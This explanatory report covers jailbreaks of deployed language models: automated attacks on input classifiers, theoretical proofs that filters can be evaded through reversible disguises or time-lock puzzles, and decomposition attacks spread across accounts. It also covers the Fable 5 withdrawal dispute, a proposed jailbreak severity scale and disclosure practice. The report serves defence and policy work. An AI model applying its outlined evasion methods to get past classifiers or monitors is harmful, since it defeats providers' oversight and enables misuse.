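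The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated black-box attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took about 660,000 queries against the first and 800,000 against the second, and triggered many flags. The paper therefore recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because checking each one separately isn't enough.

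The institute ran these tests on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban long before the attack was ready. If a provider closed accounts after 100 flagged messages, and half of the 660,000 messages were flagged, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific protections. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

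Repeated attempts help an attacker find a jailbreak, but they also give the provider more evidence of the attack. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of an honest user's messages and 10% of an attacker's. After 1,000 messages, about 39% of honest users would have at least one flag, so banning people for a single flag would be unreasonable. But the attacker would have about 100 flags, and the chance of an honest user reaching ten would be below one in a billion.

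This calculation assumes that flags fall at random among honest users, but a virologist or a security tester may trigger the classifier every day. Automatic bans after a fixed number of flags would lock out the professionals who already suffer most from over-refusal, so someone needs to look at the context before closing an account.

Long projects also give safeguards more chances to detect misuse. SC Media (2026) reports that within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke the launch version of Fable 5 into answering single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the testers also got the model to carry out several malicious steps with tools, but they didn't complete a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned against using the times to compare models.

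To monitor use over time, the provider has to keep records of what people ask. Customers have to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This reduces their privacy and could be a serious obstacle for companies with confidential material.

Providers also need to fix weaknesses quickly once someone finds them. After a disputed report of a bypass in Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also said it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

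Such patches work best against a particular technique. The UK AI Security Institute doubts that better classifiers alone will stop its automated attack, because the attack can search for a new weakness after each fix. But many successful attacks are less sophisticated. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that every weakness it found was of a known type for which defences already exist. Some developers could therefore greatly improve their security by copying measures their competitors already use.

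### Filters that can't read what they check

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge an answer from its text alone. If a forbidden answer is disguised in a way the user can reverse, the disguised text should be forbidden too, because the user can recover the answer from it. But for any harmless text and any forbidden one of limited length, some reversible disguise turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. A filter that doesn't know which disguise the user has in mind must therefore either block everything or let some forbidden answers through.

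The proof assumes that the model can apply any disguise accurately and that the filter sees only the answer. In practice, the user usually has to explain the disguise to the model, so an exchange classifier can look for that explanation in the conversation.

Glukhov and colleagues reply that reading the instructions may not be enough if they amount to a computer program. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The problem remains in practice, though, and makers of antivirus software face it too.

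Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Their proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. The steps must be done in order, so using more computers doesn't help. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, but a filter that runs for much less time can't read them.

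More precisely, let *G* be a source of varied, innocent prompts. The theorem says that there is a model *M*′ and a source *G*′ of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful answers, such that for every filter *F* much faster than *M*′,

Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*] ≈ Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*′].

A filter that accepts 99% of the innocent prompts would therefore also accept about 99% of the adversarial ones.

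This result depends on strong assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers consider plausible but haven't proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal states. The researchers also constructed *M*′ for the proof, and they call its behaviour contrived. They defend it by noting that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The theorem still doesn't show that Claude or GPT behaves like *M*′.

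The same researchers prove a similar result for filters that read the answer, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to detect. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. Plain instructions for making a known poison would be much easier to recognise.

The assumption about speed is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to decide quickly and with little compute, while the model may reason at length. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe is the only check on about 94.5% of the traffic. But the probe reads the main model's internal states, so the theorem about prompts doesn't cover it. If the model works out a hidden instruction, the probe may be able to detect the result without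 repeating the calculation. This is a reason to build some safeguards into the model's own processing, though it doesn't guarantee they will work.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

Glukhov and colleagues describe another problem that better reading can't solve. Suppose a forbidden result *w* consists of harmless parts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a plan *S* for putting them together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ).

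An attacker can split a harmful task into parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. Much of the code in ransomware, for example, does things that ordinary software also does. A filter can judge every part correctly and still not prevent the attack, because none of the parts is forbidden.

The attacker has to know *S*, know which parts to ask for, and be able to put them together, which limits the danger. A model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but that doesn't help anyone write instructions they don't already know. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case. The risk is greatest when the attacker already understands most of a project and needs help with a few steps, or can get the plan from the model as well.

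*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that developers should measure how much a set of answers helps someone work out dangerous information, even if each answer is acceptable on its own. It also warns that any proper defence will make the model less useful to honest people, since they ask the same harmless questions.

A provider that keeps an account's history has a better chance of recognising a divided task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) first tried a monitor that looked only at a user's most recent queries. It worked well when most of the queries were harmful but poorly when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones. A monitor that kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history of up to 400 worked better. But the paper describes its precision only as "non-trivial", and a provider would want much more certainty before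 banning someone.

Attackers can also divide a task between several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested this when the provider can't tell that one person controls the accounts. An attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that learned from which requests were allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time. The paper concludes that a provider needs another source of information or control to resist repeated attempts while refusing few harmless requests. For example, the provider could link accounts reliably, authorise customers for particular tasks, check some requests later or restrict how people use the outputs.

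Anthropic has begun to use authorisation in this way, through a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to some models with less restrictive biology safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes between activities such as writing ransomware, which it prohibits, and "high-risk dual use" such as penetration testing, which can be legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both, but Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual use only until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Verification would spare those people many false alarms, but it wouldn't stop someone who steals or misuses a trusted account.

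## What happens when a bypass is found in a deployed model?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic and the government then disagreed about how serious the bypass was, which they couldn't have determined from a success rate alone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. At worst, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give anyone the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

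According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Claims of a bypass still came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

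Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says that Amazon reportedly shared these findings with the Trump administration, and that they raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the US government's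 use of export controls on frontier models. Export controls are poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, since the same prompts would have worked just as well for an American criminal.

### Two accounts of the dispute

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

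In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior government official said that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the export controls. In this account, the company's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic was mostly defending its view that the bypass was minor, while the official was criticising how the company had responded to the warning. A company can be right about one finding and still give officials little confidence that it would handle a worse one well.

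The government and Anthropic sounded more cooperative by the end of June. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to watch for and address security problems in the two models, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

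Besides training the new classifier against Amazon's technique, Anthropic began sending requests the classifier blocked to Opus 4.8 and telling users when this happened. It also opened a channel for outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and earlier access to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. When someone finds a significant jailbreak, the company will notify the government and share the fix for independent testing.

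The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models.

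### Could weaker models have given the same answers?

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had revealed nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and many other weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

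If these results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. But the results don't show what else the technique might have made the model do. A prompt that makes a model find easy flaws in one codebase might also make it find hard flaws in another, and only tests on harder targets could rule that out. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. Its first statement, on June 12, described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and didn't mention the exploit code.

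The independent evidence is mixed and doesn't address this comparison directly. In Anthropic's summary of their view, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it tested only fixed attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's interim results were less reassuring, since its testers got the launch version to carry out several malicious steps after about two days. Anthropic may therefore have been right that Amazon's bypass was minor, even though a skilled team could find a more serious one.

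### Why a success rate doesn't measure severity

Suppose one jailbreak works every time but only makes a model find flaws that a free scanner also finds. Another works on 5% of attempts but produces attacks that only a few experts could write. The first succeeds 20 times as often but does almost no harm. If attempts are independent, someone using the second has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries.

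The danger of a bypass also depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. Minor ones reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. A universal jailbreak can be far more dangerous than a narrow one, even if each request is more likely to fail, because a long project needs help with every step.

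### The severity scale

Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws. Jailbreaks had no equivalent when the government acted against Fable 5. Anthropic proposed one in its June 30 announcement. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Resilient Cyber's commentary for security professionals, calls the proposal one of the most important parts of that announcement.

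In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it applies and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft that Anthropic developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google and published in July.

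*Capability gain* in the draft measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including other public models, already allow. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

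*Breadth* measures how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

*Ease of weaponisation* measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first try with a single prompt scores higher than one that takes many retries and skilled prompting.

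Ferreira's list omits one axis, *discoverability*, which measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

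The table rates two hypothetical jailbreaks under Anthropic's draft. The Forum's version could weight the criteria differently, but the two cases differ so much that their ranking should stay the same.

| Axis | Jailbreak that finds a well-known flaw | Jailbreak that gives expert help with many attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because ordinary scanners find the flaw too | 4, because the output is at expert level and the consequences are severe |
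| Breadth | Not scored | Full score, because it works on many types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Full score, because one prompt works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full score, because someone has posted it online |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The well-known flaw gets the lowest level even if the jailbreak is public and always works. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would also have been CJS-0. The expert jailbreak would score lower if its finder had spent months on it and told only the developer. Its score would then jump if the jailbreak leaked, even though the model hadn't changed.

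Ratings also change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been rated severe, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it at the time. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is reasonable for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the existing danger. But it means that when one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models are rated less severe. Total risk rises, but each company can say that its failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

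The scale alone wouldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5. The two sides would still have had to agree on the capability gain, where a score of zero ends the assessment. The scale's main benefit would have been to focus the argument on a question they could test.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

A severity rating helps only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how difficult it can be to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release.

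Of the companies examined, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. A researcher has to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades each submission by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even ones it has already fixed. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

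Anthropic's new channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open than its channel for weapons jailbreaks, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 withdrawal, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous.

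Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, and takes reports of them through feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no confirmation that their report was received. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

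Companies may have legal reasons for not answering, since a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Developers also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

Companies can also warn each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, which covers member firms including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI wasn't among the Forum's six members in June 2026, so a warning that stays within the Forum wouldn't reach it, even though jailbreaks often transfer between models.

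Some researchers announce a jailbreak without releasing it. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak. It is unclear whether a developer received or fixed it. Withholding a technique keeps it from criminals but also prevents others from checking that it works or rating its severity.

### Should researchers publish attacks?

The strongest reason against publishing a working jailbreak is that criminals can use it before the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A published attack may also work on other models whose developers had no warning.

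Secrecy protects the public only while nobody else finds the same jailbreak. Suppose 20 other groups are looking, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding it before the developer fixes it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Rediscovery is especially likely for weakly protected models, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques. Secrecy gains more time when the attack took experts months to develop.

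Publication can also pressure a company that ignores private reports. It lets other researchers check the finding and gives customers and lawmakers a more accurate picture of the risk. But it doesn't guarantee a fix. FAR.AI showed that a jailbreak posted for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next.

Software security has a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher reports the flaw privately and may publish it after the company has had a limited period, usually a few months, to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has organised this between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers can choose not to take part.

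Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle jailbreak reports. It would grade them by a common standard, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics on how quickly each company fixes problems. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes, but would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

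This system works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A developer can block a reported prompt within days while similar prompts still work, so it may be hard to say when the problem is fixed. A deadline at least prevents the developer from delaying publication indefinitely. For open-weight models, even a good fix protects only people who use the new version, because the developer can't change copies already downloaded.
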